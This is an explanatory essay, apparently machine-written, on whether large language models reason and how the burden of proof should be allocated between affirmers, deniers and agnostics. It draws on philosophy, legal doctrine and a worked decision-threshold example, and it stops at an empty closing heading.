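# The burden of proof in claims that neural networks reason

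## What is being claimed when someone says that a neural network reasons?

A neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The best-known networks today are the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT, which answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether these systems reason and about which side has the burden of proof, meaning the obligation to support its claim. Affirmers assert that a given system reasons, deniers assert that it does not, and agnostics assert neither.

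Much of the disagreement over whether neural networks reason comes from the word "reasons" itself. One person can say that a network reasons and another can deny it, even when they agree on every fact about its output, because they use the word for different things. It helps to know what is being claimed before deciding who bears the burden of proof.

### How a language model produces an answer

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output on. Training adjusts the weights gradually, over millions or billions of examples, until the network does its task well. An LLM's basic task is predicting text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for any run of tokens it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write,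 it picks a likely token, appends it, and runs again on the longer text.

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. A mechanism called attention lets the network combine information from different tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the network has to connect "it" with "class".

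A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers to produce a model that can chat. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have also trained models to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. The industry calls these reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then gave a forced explanation of how each line fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

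Calling a system a "reasoning model" does not show that it reasons. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) traces how computer scientists came to use "reasoning" to mean output laid out in steps, regardless of the logic of the system that produces it.

### What a correct answer would have to involve

Take a short logic problem:

> If the flag is up, the museum is open. If the museum is open, the café is open. The café is closed. Is the flag up?

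Suppose we tell an LLM that the café is closed, that a closed café means a closed museum, and that a closed museum means no flag. We ask whether the flag is flying, and it correctly answers "No". Whether it reasoned depends on what the person making the claim requires of reasoning besides a correct answer.

In the performance sense, a system reasons if it reliably solves problems that call for inference, however it does so. Engineers mostly use the word this way. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes researchers judging reasoning by whether a model maintains coherent chains of inference, adapts across domains and revises its conclusions when given new evidence. One correct "No" is almost no evidence by this standard, since a coin flip would be right half the time. The model would also have to answer correctly when the sentences are shuffled, when a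 gift shop replaces the café, when there are ten links instead of two, and in the harder case where the café is open and the right answer is that the flag's status can't be determined.

Højer's paper gives a way to make this exact. It treats the model as a function $\kappa$ that takes a text $x$ and returns probabilities for what comes next. If $y$ follows from $x$ by some logical rule, the model should satisfy $\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$ for every such pair, with $\delta$ small. Rewording the problem without changing its logic should also shift the probabilities by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$. If a model gives "No" a probability of 0.97 in the café version and 0.90 in the gift-shop version, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.07. Højer denies that language models reason, and he thinks small values of $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ would show only that the model's predictions are stable. Someone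 using "reasons" in the performance sense would answer that small values are all the claim requires.

In the process sense, a system reasoned its way to "No" only if the answer came from inner steps that follow from one another in the right way, and philosophers differ on how strictly to define "the right way". Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, distinguish computations tied to a particular content from computations that run the same way whatever the content. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is tied to its content, and so is answering "No" because puzzles with this wording usually end in "no". A content-independent computation would work back along the two conditionals, and would do this equally well for flags and for invented words. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a stricter account, which also requires sentence-like inner representations and a built-in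 logical rule that acts on their structure. Buckner has proposed a looser one, on which flexible judgements of similarity can be enough. His example is a group of lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed.

A model could correctly answer "No" from a memorised template without reasoning at all. It could also reason and get the answer wrong, since, as Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think*, a bad rule is still a rule and a bad inference is still an inference. For example, a system that always inferred "A" from "if A then B" and "B" would be following a bad rule, and it would fail the puzzle's open-café version.

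Some philosophers hold that a reasoner must respond to reasons as reasons. Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition" requires the reasoner to take its premises to justify its conclusion. For Robert Brandom, reasoning belongs to a social practice in which speakers commit themselves to claims, gain or lose the entitlement to make them, and hold one another to account. Someone who answers "No" is then obliged to give up a premise or offer an explanation if another person points out of the window at the flag. A chat model can produce the words of a retraction, but *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which builds on Brandom, holds that LLMs only generate candidate moves in this practice and that humans settle what those moves count for. On accounts like these, solving more puzzles does little to show that a model reasons. On the most demanding of these accounts, LLMs do not reason if they have no beliefs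 or intentions, and Millière and Buckner call the case for LLM reasoning on such views "somewhat tenuous".

People who say that a neural network reasons sometimes mean that it reasons as humans do. The evidence for this claim would include mistakes as well as successes. People do worse on logic problems whose content conflicts with their beliefs, and Millière and Buckner report experiments by Lampinen and colleagues in which LLMs showed the same weakness. By that measure, a model that made mistakes when the correct conclusion sounded unbelievable would seem more human than one that never did. Reasoning as humans do may also require experience of the things that text describes, such as flags and cafés, which a network trained only on text lacks. But showing that a network does not reason as humans do would not refute someone who claimed only that it performs reliably.

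### Which system the claim is about

A claim that something reasons needs to identify that thing as carefully as it defines "reasons". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro lists five things that writers call "LLMs", from base models to deployed products. He makes his strongest claims about systems with tools, memory and feedback, and very few about base models.

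"Transformers can reason" is a claim about an architecture. It means that at least one transformer, with some setting of its weights, reasons. Experimenters could establish this by training a single small transformer only on puzzles like the one about the flag and showing that it solved them in the right way. Failures by ChatGPT could not refute the claim, because a different training run might succeed. Refuting it would take a proof about what the architecture can compute.

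The claim that a product reasons requires tests of that product, with the tools, instructions and settings its users get. A small transformer's success is weak evidence for such a claim. Millière and Buckner discuss a transformer that learned a general method for tracing variables through short programs, and they write that it is complicated whether the finding carries over to LLMs trained on ordinary text.

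A product can also solve a problem when the network inside it may not have done the reasoning. Suppose the product translates the flag puzzle into symbols, sends them to a separate logic program and returns "No". The product as a whole has solved the puzzle, so it reasons in the performance sense. The network contributed the translation, but the logic program took the step from premises to conclusion. Gottlieb and colleagues make a similar point about eyesight. Seeing involves inferences by the early visual system, yet nobody says that the person who sees has made them.

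Trained models without tools raise smaller versions of the same problem. A base model given the flag puzzle may continue with another exercise instead of an answer, which is little evidence of whether it could find the answer. A reasoning model that first writes "the museum is closed" can use that line as input for its next step, so its success is evidence about the network together with its chain of thought, not evidence that the network could answer immediately.

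### Three recent verdicts

Three recent papers reach three different verdicts on much the same systems, and most of the difference lies in what each asks for.

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish inference from association by what can change a mental transition. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that the fish was poisoned. Such an association can be weakened only by extinction, which presents one item repeatedly without the other, or counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to it. Reasons can change an inference. Applying this distinction to LLMs, they treat more training on text as extinction, since a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after enough text in which the words do not occur together. They treat training on human ratings as counterconditioning, because a low score discourages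 a response. Increasing the randomness of the output does not count as changing a transition, because it does not act on any particular one.

A model may still seem to reason during a conversation. If a user says that the café is open after all, the model's answer may change from "No" to "cannot tell", which looks very much like responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that it isn't, because a reason has to be believed before anyone can act on it, and an LLM's beliefs (if it has any) are stored in its weights, which stay fixed during a chat. They conclude that if LLMs think at all, they probably only associate.

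The conclusion is conditional, and its weak point is the step about conversation. The paper counts momentary judgements as thoughts alongside standing beliefs, but looks for the model's reasons only among standing beliefs. Yet a person who could not form lasting memories could still follow the flag puzzle and change their answer on hearing about the café. It is also difficult to think of an intervention on an LLM that the test would count as rational, since anything that changes the weights counts as conditioning and anything else cannot supply a belief. The paper's more modest fallback is that nobody can tell whether conversation works by reasons without already assuming that LLMs infer, which supports agnosticism better than denial.

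By contrast, Kempt and Lavie (2026) widen the concept of reasoning in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They describe reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be "purely behavioral". Their claim covers only reasoning models. They allow that earlier LLMs may have deserved the label "stochastic parrots", a well-known phrase for systems that recombine language without understanding it. In their view, a reasoning model does more because it works from its own intermediate text, tests paths and corrects itself. They grant that it lacks common sense and breaks easily. They argue that people also learn much of their reasoning by imitation and use methods whose principles they never grasp.

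On this view, a model that writes out the steps from the closed café to the lowered flag has reasoned, provided that writing them helped it reach the answer. That condition is open to doubt. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of a chain of thought had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and in which models trained on nonsensical chains sometimes did better.

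*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that LLMs only appear to perform abduction, the inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, an LLM may suggest a weak battery and thickened oil, then name the battery as more likely. According to the paper, the model is producing a probable sequence of words, which looks like weighing hypotheses because people who were making inferences wrote the training text.

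### Floridi's argument from definition

Luciano Floridi has argued since 2023 that AI is agency without intelligence. Gilestro reconstructs the argument in three lines:

- P1. Intelligence requires the processing of mental content or meanings.
- P2. LLMs work statistically on the formal structure of texts, and not on their meaning.
- C. LLMs therefore lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

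The conclusion follows from the premises. Gilestro objects that once someone accepts both premises, no observation of an LLM's behaviour can bear on the conclusion, because they can explain correct answers as sophisticated statistics and articulate reasoning as simulated reasoning. Everybody agrees that the "No" about the flag came out of a probability distribution shaped by training. P2 adds that nothing in the computation engaged with what the sentences mean, and Gilestro finds no statement in Floridi's work of what evidence would show otherwise. He makes the same objection to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), which argues that LLMs sidestep the problem of connecting words to the world by exploiting text that humans have already connected to it.

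Gilestro does not discuss Floridi and colleagues' paper on abduction, but that paper makes an argument of the same form. It holds that genuine abduction requires evaluating whether explanations are true, and that an LLM only samples likely continuations, so an LLM does not perform abduction, however good its explanations. The charge partly fits this version. Floridi and colleagues attribute success on reasoning tests to patterns in the training data, and they read failure on altered problems as a sign that the model lacks comprehension. They say that adding an engine for abduction to a future model "would only reinforce our point", since it would show that current LLMs need one. All three outcomes end up supporting the same conclusion. However, they limit their claim to current mainstream models, and they make a testable prediction that people can adapt to a puzzle with a twist unlike anything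 in the training data, where an LLM may fail. But they never say that a model which kept passing such tests would change their minds.

Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if given independent criteria for engaging with meaning that some finding about behaviour or internal mechanism could meet or fail. Each criterion must also be testable in practice, apply to humans and animals just as it does to models, and be fixed before the results come in. For the flag puzzle, a defender of Floridi might propose that a model reasons if some internal state tracks whether the museum is open, if flipping that state changes the answer as the two conditionals require, and if both hold for words absent from the model's training data. Floridi might reject this test as too easy, but any replacement that met Gilestro's conditions would do.

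A denier could also refuse the demand with some justification, because nobody asks which observation would refute the statement that no bachelor is married. Floridi could present P1 as a definition of "reasoning" and defend it as the best one available. P2 would still need evidence, because it describes particular machines. The dispute with Kempt and Lavie would then be largely about which definition to adopt. They would owe an argument for theirs too, because a denier can accept everything they report about reasoning models and still reject the word "reasoning".

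## Who bears the burden of proof, those who affirm reasoning or those who deny it?

Saying that Kempt and Lavie must argue for their definition places a burden of proof on them. People who affirm machine reasoning and people who deny it constantly place this burden on each other, usually without explaining why it falls where it does or what follows if nobody meets it. Philosophers and lawyers have fairly detailed answers to these questions for other disputes, and most of those answers apply here.

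### What a burden of proof is

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines the burden of proof as an allocation in reasoned dialogue that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. The required strength can be zero. In an example from *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct normally doesn't have to supply evidence, but anyone who rejects the remark has to say why.

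Courts have the most developed rules on the burden of proof. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can win just by showing that the prosecution's case is weak. Walton explains this imbalance by the purpose of the trial. Evidence about past events is uncertain, so some verdicts will be wrong, and the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go. Where less is at stake, the law may require only a preponderance of the evidence. The burden can also shift during a trial, as when a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it.

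American courts separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion. A party meets the first by offering enough evidence for a jury to consider the issue, and the second only by convincing the jury to the required standard. People arguing about LLMs often treat the two as one. If an affirmer presents a hundred correct answers to puzzles like the one about the flag, a denier can no longer fairly reply that "there is no evidence that it reasons". The denier can still say that the evidence is unpersuasive, because a memorised template could have produced the answers.

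A presumption lets someone infer one fact from another until contrary evidence appears. If a person has been missing for more than seven years without explanation, a court may presume that the person is dead, but it drops the presumption if the person is found alive. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher built a presumption into the burden of proof itself. In his 1977 account, as Walton reports it, whoever opens a discussion by asserting A carries the burden of proving A throughout, and not-A is presumed until they meet that burden.

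*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* adds a distinction between the requirement to have evidence and the requirement to provide it. A foreigner needs a visa to be in the United States, but has to show it only on certain occasions, such as at an airport. An engineer who privately believes that a model reasons needs evidence for that belief even if nobody asks. This requirement remains after the engineer meets it, whereas the requirement to provide evidence can pass back and forth between two people. If a recruit says he is in pain and his sergeant denies it, the recruit can point out that a girder has just fallen on him, and the sergeant then has to provide evidence for his denial.

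None of these rules guarantees that the winner is right. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, in which the audience voted before and after hearing two speakers, and the speaker who gained votes won. If, in an audience of a hundred, the number who thought that ChatGPT reasons rose from ten to thirty-five during such a debate, the affirmer would win with sixty-five people still unconvinced.

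### What deniers and agnostics owe

The usual maxim, "He who asserts must prove", applies to those who deny reasoning as well as those who affirm it. "The model does not reason" is an assertion about a particular machine, and it could be false. People sometimes exempt deniers because they take the maxim to cover only claims that something exists.

Suppose Ann says that a model reasoned its way to "No" about the flag, Ben says that it only completed a familiar pattern, and Cara says that she can't tell. Walton calls the exchange between Ann and Ben a dispute, because each defends the negation of the other's claim, and he divides the burden equally between them. Ann and Cara have only what he calls a weakly opposed difference of opinion, in which Ann carries the whole burden. By the same rule, Ben carries the whole burden when he argues with Cara, even if Ann has already failed to convince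 her.

The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately compared people who forget where the burden of proof lies to an army that could have held its fort but marches out and loses in the open field. A sceptic about machine reasoning is in a strong position when saying only "You haven't shown that it reasons". Many go further and claim "It does not reason", which is much harder to defend.

Sceptics can also take on a burden of proof without noticing. If Cara explains the model's success by saying that the puzzle was in its training data, she has made a new claim that she must prove, like a defendant who pleads insanity. Affirmers do the same when they explain away a failure by saying that the model misread the question. Questions can also contain assertions. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks, and the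 government answers without challenging the description. It is easy to make the same mistake when answering "Why can LLMs only imitate reasoning?" or "How did the model reason its way to that proof?"

An agnostic who has no view doesn't need to argue for having none, but one who holds that people *ought* to have no view is making a claim, and *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* treats this committed neutrality as a position that needs evidence. Gottlieb and colleagues take on that burden with their fallback claim that nobody can tell whether a conversation changes an LLM's answers by way of reasons. They would have to show that the available evidence can't decide the matter. That is less than an affirmer or denier has to show, since either must establish both that the evidence can decide it and which answer the evidence supports.

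### Arguing from a lack of proof

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Both versions are common in this debate. Some people conclude that LLMs don't reason because nobody has shown that they do, while others conclude that LLMs do reason because nobody has shown that they don't.

Textbooks traditionally list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, but specialists disagree about whether it always is one. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) contrasts Walton, who accepts some arguments from ignorance as reasonable, with Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who reject every instance. In Walton's best case, the FBI thoroughly investigates whether a man named Bob is a Soviet spy, finds no evidence that he is, and tentatively concludes that he isn't. Walton wonders whether this is an argument from ignorance,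 since a thorough search leaves the investigators knowing something about Bob. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about which arguments to call arguments from ignorance.

The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose the investigators start with a 50% probability that Bob is a spy, and that they never find evidence against innocent people. If their methods would expose nine spies in ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If their methods would expose only one spy in ten, it falls only to about 47%.

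The same goes for networks. The lack of proof that a model reasons counts against it to the extent that it has failed tests a reasoner would probably pass. The lack of proof that it doesn't reason counts in its favour if it has passed tests that would probably have caught a non-reasoner. A claim in the process sense is harder to test, because a test that checks only final answers may miss a model that gets them in the wrong way.

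Rules about the burden of proof can also make an argument from ignorance acceptable within an institution. In a case Walton describes, a woman sued a dry cleaner over a lost dress. She had no receipt and the cleaner's books showed no record of the dress, so the judge ruled for the cleaner. It would have been fallacious for her to argue that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner couldn't prove she hadn't. The judge decided who had to pay without establishing where the dress was.

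### How the cost of a mistake sets a threshold

Sometimes people have to act before the evidence is in. In Walton's example, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, even with no evidence that it is. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, a man wants to clean some gutters but doesn't know whether the only ladder long enough is safe. Without good evidence that it is, he should stay off it, because he values his life more than clean gutters.

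A short calculation shows how good the evidence has to be. Let $p$ be the probability that a system reasons, in whatever sense matters for the decision. Let $A$ be the loss from acting as if the system reasons when it doesn't (false attribution), and let $D$ be the loss from acting as if it doesn't when it does (false denial), both relative to having made the right choice.

Acting as if the system reasons goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)A$. Acting as if it doesn't has an expected cost of $pD$. The first is smaller than the second when

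$$p > \frac{A}{A+D}$$

Suppose an engineering firm is considering letting a model approve wiring plans for unusual buildings without a human check. If the model can't work through a new plan, dropping the check may lead to a fire. If it can, and the firm pays an engineer to check anyway, the firm wastes some money. If the first error is nine times as bad as the second, we can set $A = 9$ and $D = 1$. The threshold is then 9/10, so the firm should drop the human check only if it is more than 90% confident that the model can work through new plans.

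Suppose a school is deciding whether to collect phones before a logic exam. If it wrongly assumes that the model on the phones can solve new problems, it annoys some students. If it wrongly assumes that the model can't, the exam is worthless. With $A$ at 1 and $D$ at 4, the threshold is 1/5, so the school should collect the phones if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the model can solve new problems.

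An adviser to both institutions who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model reasons should tell the firm to keep its engineer and the school to collect the phones. At the firm, trusting the model has an expected loss of 4.5, against 0.5 for checking. At the school, leaving the phones has an expected loss of 2, against 0.5 for collecting them. The two recommendations are consistent because the stakes differ. But the stakes don't affect whether the model reasons, so the threshold for acting shouldn't also govern belief. If it did, the adviser would have to believe at the firm that the model doesn't reason and at the school that it does, on the same evidence.

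*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* argues that when the only aim is to find the truth, both sides are equally required to have evidence. Whatever raises the probability that the model reasons lowers the probability that it doesn't by the same amount, so the standard can't be stricter for one conclusion than for the other. The paper cites the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who call this kind of investigation "an interest-free inquiry into the state of the world", and includes them among writers who would say that there can be no burden of proof without a standard of proof. On that view, someone who only wants to know whether a network reasons has no burden to assign and should just adjust a probability as evidence arrives.

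Public statements complicate this a little, because making one is an action. A company that wrongly tells hospitals that its model reasons may cause harm, and so may a critic who wrongly tells a school that the model can't. People can therefore consider the possible harm when deciding what to say and how carefully to say it, but that harm isn't evidence about whether the model reasons.

### Placing the burden on affirmers

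"Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, ridicules three mistakes of AI researchers. According to Ireson-Paine's summary, McDermott admits to making them himself. One is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. In the central passage, quoted by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", merely begging the question.

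On Walton's account, someone begs the question by asking an opponent to grant the very thing they were obliged to prove. The researcher had to show that the program understands, but chose a name that presupposes it. In the longer quotation in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, McDermott proposes calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

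Mitchell applies the point to tests as well as programs. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. A high score then leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", although the score alone supports only a claim about the benchmark.

The remedy is easy to apply to LLMs by calling the reasoning model G0034 and its chain of thought "intermediate text". G0034 reads the flag puzzle, writes that the museum is closed, writes that the flag is down, and answers "No". It does the same when invented words replace the flag and the museum. Some people will find this convincing and others won't, but the word "reasoning" won't have influenced their judgment.

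McDermott's presumption of guilt applies only to the researcher, though, and only for begging the question. A loop named UNDERSTAND might happen to understand something, with or without the name, so a denier can't use McDermott to show that LLMs don't reason. Removing the name is also a remedy for labels that deniers like. "Stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" describe what a critic thinks the system does, and anyone who argues from those labels is begging the question too.

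The *Quanta* essay, published in July 2026, applies McDermott's phrase to reasoning models and their "thinking tokens", though it accepts that the models produce significant and accurate results. It quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who objects to a habit of claiming abilities early because they might eventually become real: "That's not science. That is investment." Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. That is reasonable when the subject is performance, but it doesn't answer Kambhampati's complaint, which concerns explanations of how the models succeed. Bubeck also offers such an explanation in the essay when he says that OpenAI's model is "reasoning like a human would".

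Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, also wants those who affirm reasoning to hold back, but his reasons have more to do with how LLMs work. He denies that a simple question-answering system has beliefs, partly because it has no access to a world it could check its words against. He finds reasoning "harder to settle", because the rules of logic work the same way for any subject. In his example, if every squirgle is splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred must be splonky, whatever a squirgle is.

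Shanahan judges whether a system reasons by whether people can trust its arguments. They can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the structure of the inference. To trust an LLM's arguments fully, he writes, someone would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism that does the same. Until then, he advises caution in describing what LLMs do as reasoning, "properly speaking".

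Shanahan revised the paper in February 2023, more than a year before the first reasoning models, and some of his caution rested on mistakes that were common then. The point about mechanism does not depend on how many mistakes a model makes. But full trust is a very high standard, since people reason and nobody fully trusts their arguments. It suits the engineering firm better than someone who is merely curious. Shanahan also says he isn't arguing that an LLM-based system could never deserve such descriptions, so his advice fits an agnostic better than a denier.

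Placing the burden on affirmers works well if it only requires them to support what they say, but badly as a permanent default in favour of denial. Rescher's presumption goes against whoever opens the discussion, so if a denier opens by asserting that LLMs do not reason, the presumption is that they do. Two conversations about the same model, with the same evidence, would then start from opposite defaults if different sides opened them. Appealing to the accepted view instead of the order of speaking leads to a similar problem. Another paper on the subject, also called *Burden of Proof* (1998), points out that the accepted view varies with the audience. In a company that sells reasoning models, denial is the surprising claim, while in a seminar on Brandom affirmation may well be.

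### Placing the burden on deniers

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend the opposite default for chat systems such as ChatGPT. Their argument concerns mental states in general and begins with how people attribute minds to one another. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagines a lifelong pen pal you have never seen. You would conclude that the pen pal had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote equally good letters just because it was a machine. Because chat systems converse coherently and knowledgeably about many subjects, Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people should take them to have minds unless there is a defeater, a special reason to think that the appearances mislead.

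Grzankowski and colleagues examine two families of possible defeaters, one based on failures to generalise and the other on how LLMs arise and operate, and find neither decisive. They explicitly place the burden of proof on critics who argue that an LLM's causal history rules out mental states altogether.

Their default resembles the legal presumption of death and has a similar weakness. Courts presume that people missing for seven years are dead because most of them are. Coherent conversation was an excellent sign of a mind when every good conversationalist was human. That record is weaker evidence about machines that learned to converse from human text, so a denier can ask why the presumption should extend to them. Grzankowski and colleagues would reply that having skin or a circulatory system seems irrelevant to having a mind. That may be right, and it removes one reason for treating machines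 differently, but it doesn't show that conversation is still a reliable sign of a mind.

They also limit their default to states that make few demands on whatever has them, such as belief. On a lean account they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. They say that "rational deliberation", like consciousness and moral agency, may be considerably more demanding, because it tends to presuppose a richly integrated cognitive architecture. So the default probably covers reasoning in the performance sense. It might also cover a modest version of the process sense, on which the inner steps only need the right content and effects. It doesn't cover the account on which a reasoner must take its premises to justify its conclusion, so anyone who affirms reasoning in that sense has to argue for it.

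Grzankowski and colleagues also appeal to ordinary speech. They treat the fact that many people already describe LLMs in mental terms as defeasible evidence about what the terms mean. Anyone whose theory departs far from common usage then has to justify the departure, for instance by explaining why so many people are mistaken. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people can be mistaken in this way, as some were about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot. But if people say that a model "reasons" because its maker sells it as a reasoning model, their usage can't justify the maker's choice of name. McDermott's objection then applies to the public's usage too, because the public is repeating the maker's mnemonic.

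Gilestro argues that evidence has shifted the burden of proof. For most of the history of AI, he says, it was sensible to presume that machines lacked intelligence, since they showed few signs of it. He thinks that the behaviour of LLMs and studies of their inner workings have removed the grounds for that presumption. Blanket denial, he says, is now a substantive claim that needs its own evidence, though he does not say that the case against the presumption proves LLMs intelligent.

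He spares one kind of agnostic. A disciplined agnostic names the specific question that remains open, takes account of the evidence so far, and says what would change their mind. An undisciplined one refuses to update whatever happens, and Gilestro holds that this merely keeps the old presumption alive "under the cover of caution". Cara would count as disciplined if she said, for example, that she doubts whether the model follows the two conditionals and would stop doubting if it did equally well with invented words and longer chains. (Gilestro has a stricter challenge for sceptics, the concession test, which bears on what both sides could agree to in advance.)

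Gilestro argues that denying machine intelligence is no longer the privileged position, which he describes as the most contested claim in his paper. He means intelligence in a functional sense, the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments. Applying the claim to reasoning takes an extra step, although a short one for the performance sense. The larger problem is that if the old presumption against machine intelligence has gone, no opposite presumption automatically replaces it, and both those who affirm it and those who deny it have to argue for their view. Gilestro mostly keeps to this, but at one point he proposes asking "what failures would warrant revising the default attribution downward?" That would make attribution the new default, which his argument does not justify.

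### Matching the burden to the claim

The remaining option is for each person to support what they assert, with stronger claims needing more support. This fits Walton's treatment of disputes and explains what was right about the other two allocations. McDermott's researcher and Gilestro's blanket denier both asserted something, but the researcher supported it with a name and the denier with a presumption that no longer holds.

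Claims about machine reasoning vary widely in strength. "This model solves flag puzzles, including ones with invented words" can be tested in an afternoon. "It solves them by inner steps that follow from one another in the right way" also requires evidence about the inside of the model. Denials vary too. "This model did not reason its way to this answer" concerns a single event, "no current LLM reasons" covers hundreds of systems, and "no neural network could reason" covers every possible network. The philosopher William Lycan holds that a theorist who calls something impossible, when it isn't obviously so, "owes us an argument". *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* finds this very controversial if it means that people may believe in a possibility with no evidence at all. It is much easier to accept as a rule about who should speak next, and under that rule anyone who claims that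 no neural network could reason has a heavy obligation to argue for it.

Under this allocation, people who assert one claim but support a narrower one still have most of the original claim to prove, even if they haven't lied. A model's correct answers support a claim about its performance, but they are not enough to show that it reasons as humans do. Similarly, someone who says that LLMs cannot reason needs more evidence than a list of wrong answers from one product, which only supports a claim about that product.

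Both sides must meet the same standard, which is to give evidence that makes their claim probable. A denier might object that this is unfair, because one clear example would establish that some LLM reasons, whereas nobody can examine every LLM to show that none does. The denier does have more work to do, but that is because they chose a claim about every LLM when they could have claimed only that a particular one doesn't reason. For claims about hidden inner steps, the affirmer may have the harder job.

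If both sides fail to meet their burden of proof, the question stays unresolved. That would be a problem for a court, which has to decide whether to release the defendant, but people trying to find out whether a network reasons can leave the question open for as long as they like. Anyone who has to act in the meantime can use the cost threshold, which requires a probability but no verdict.

This allocation of the burden doesn't supply a starting probability. Walton lists a claim's initial plausibility among the things that set its burden, which is why someone can say dinosaurs are extinct without giving evidence. A denier could accept that both sides have to support their claims and still maintain that the claims aren't equally probable at the start, because a machine that reasons is much stranger than one that merely seems to. This claim about prior odds also needs support.

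## Is machine reasoning an extraordinary claim?

Sceptics often defend a low starting probability for machine reasoning by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If machine reasoning is an extraordinary claim, a hundred correct answers to logic puzzles may be far too little evidence to establish it. Whether the claim is extraordinary depends on what "extraordinary" means and on where people get their prior odds, the odds they give a claim before seeing the new evidence.

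### From miracles to Carl Sagan

The maxim grew out of arguments about miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume considers someone who reports seeing a dead man come back to life. He asks whether it is more probable that the report is false or that the event happened, and he rejects whichever would be "the greater miracle". He compares the two sides by counting past observations. A hundred observations against fifty leave the matter doubtful, but a hundred against one justify a fairly strong belief.

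Pierre-Simon Laplace argued in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. Witnesses can lie or make mistakes, and the less likely the event, the more likely it is that they have done so. In his example, an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black, and a witness who is right 99 times in 100 says that someone has drawn the white ball. In a million draws, the white ball will come up about once, but the witness will also mistake about 10,000 black balls for white ones. A report of the white ball is therefore true only about one time in 10,000.

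Laplace calls an event extraordinary if it belongs to a class with very few members. Drawing the number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers is just as improbable as drawing the only white ball among a million, but it seems ordinary because nobody puts that number in a class of its own. People who call machine reasoning extraordinary have also chosen a class. A chat model is one of billions of machines, almost none of which reason. It also belongs to the class of things that can solve the flag puzzle with invented words, and until recently nearly all of those were people.

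The modern wording comes from the 1970s. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review* that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof". The astronomer Carl Sagan preferred "evidence" to "proof". In the mailing-list post *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, Mullins (2015) locates Sagan's version in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Sagan repeated it in *Broca's Brain* (1979), in a discussion of levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids.

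### What "extraordinary" should mean

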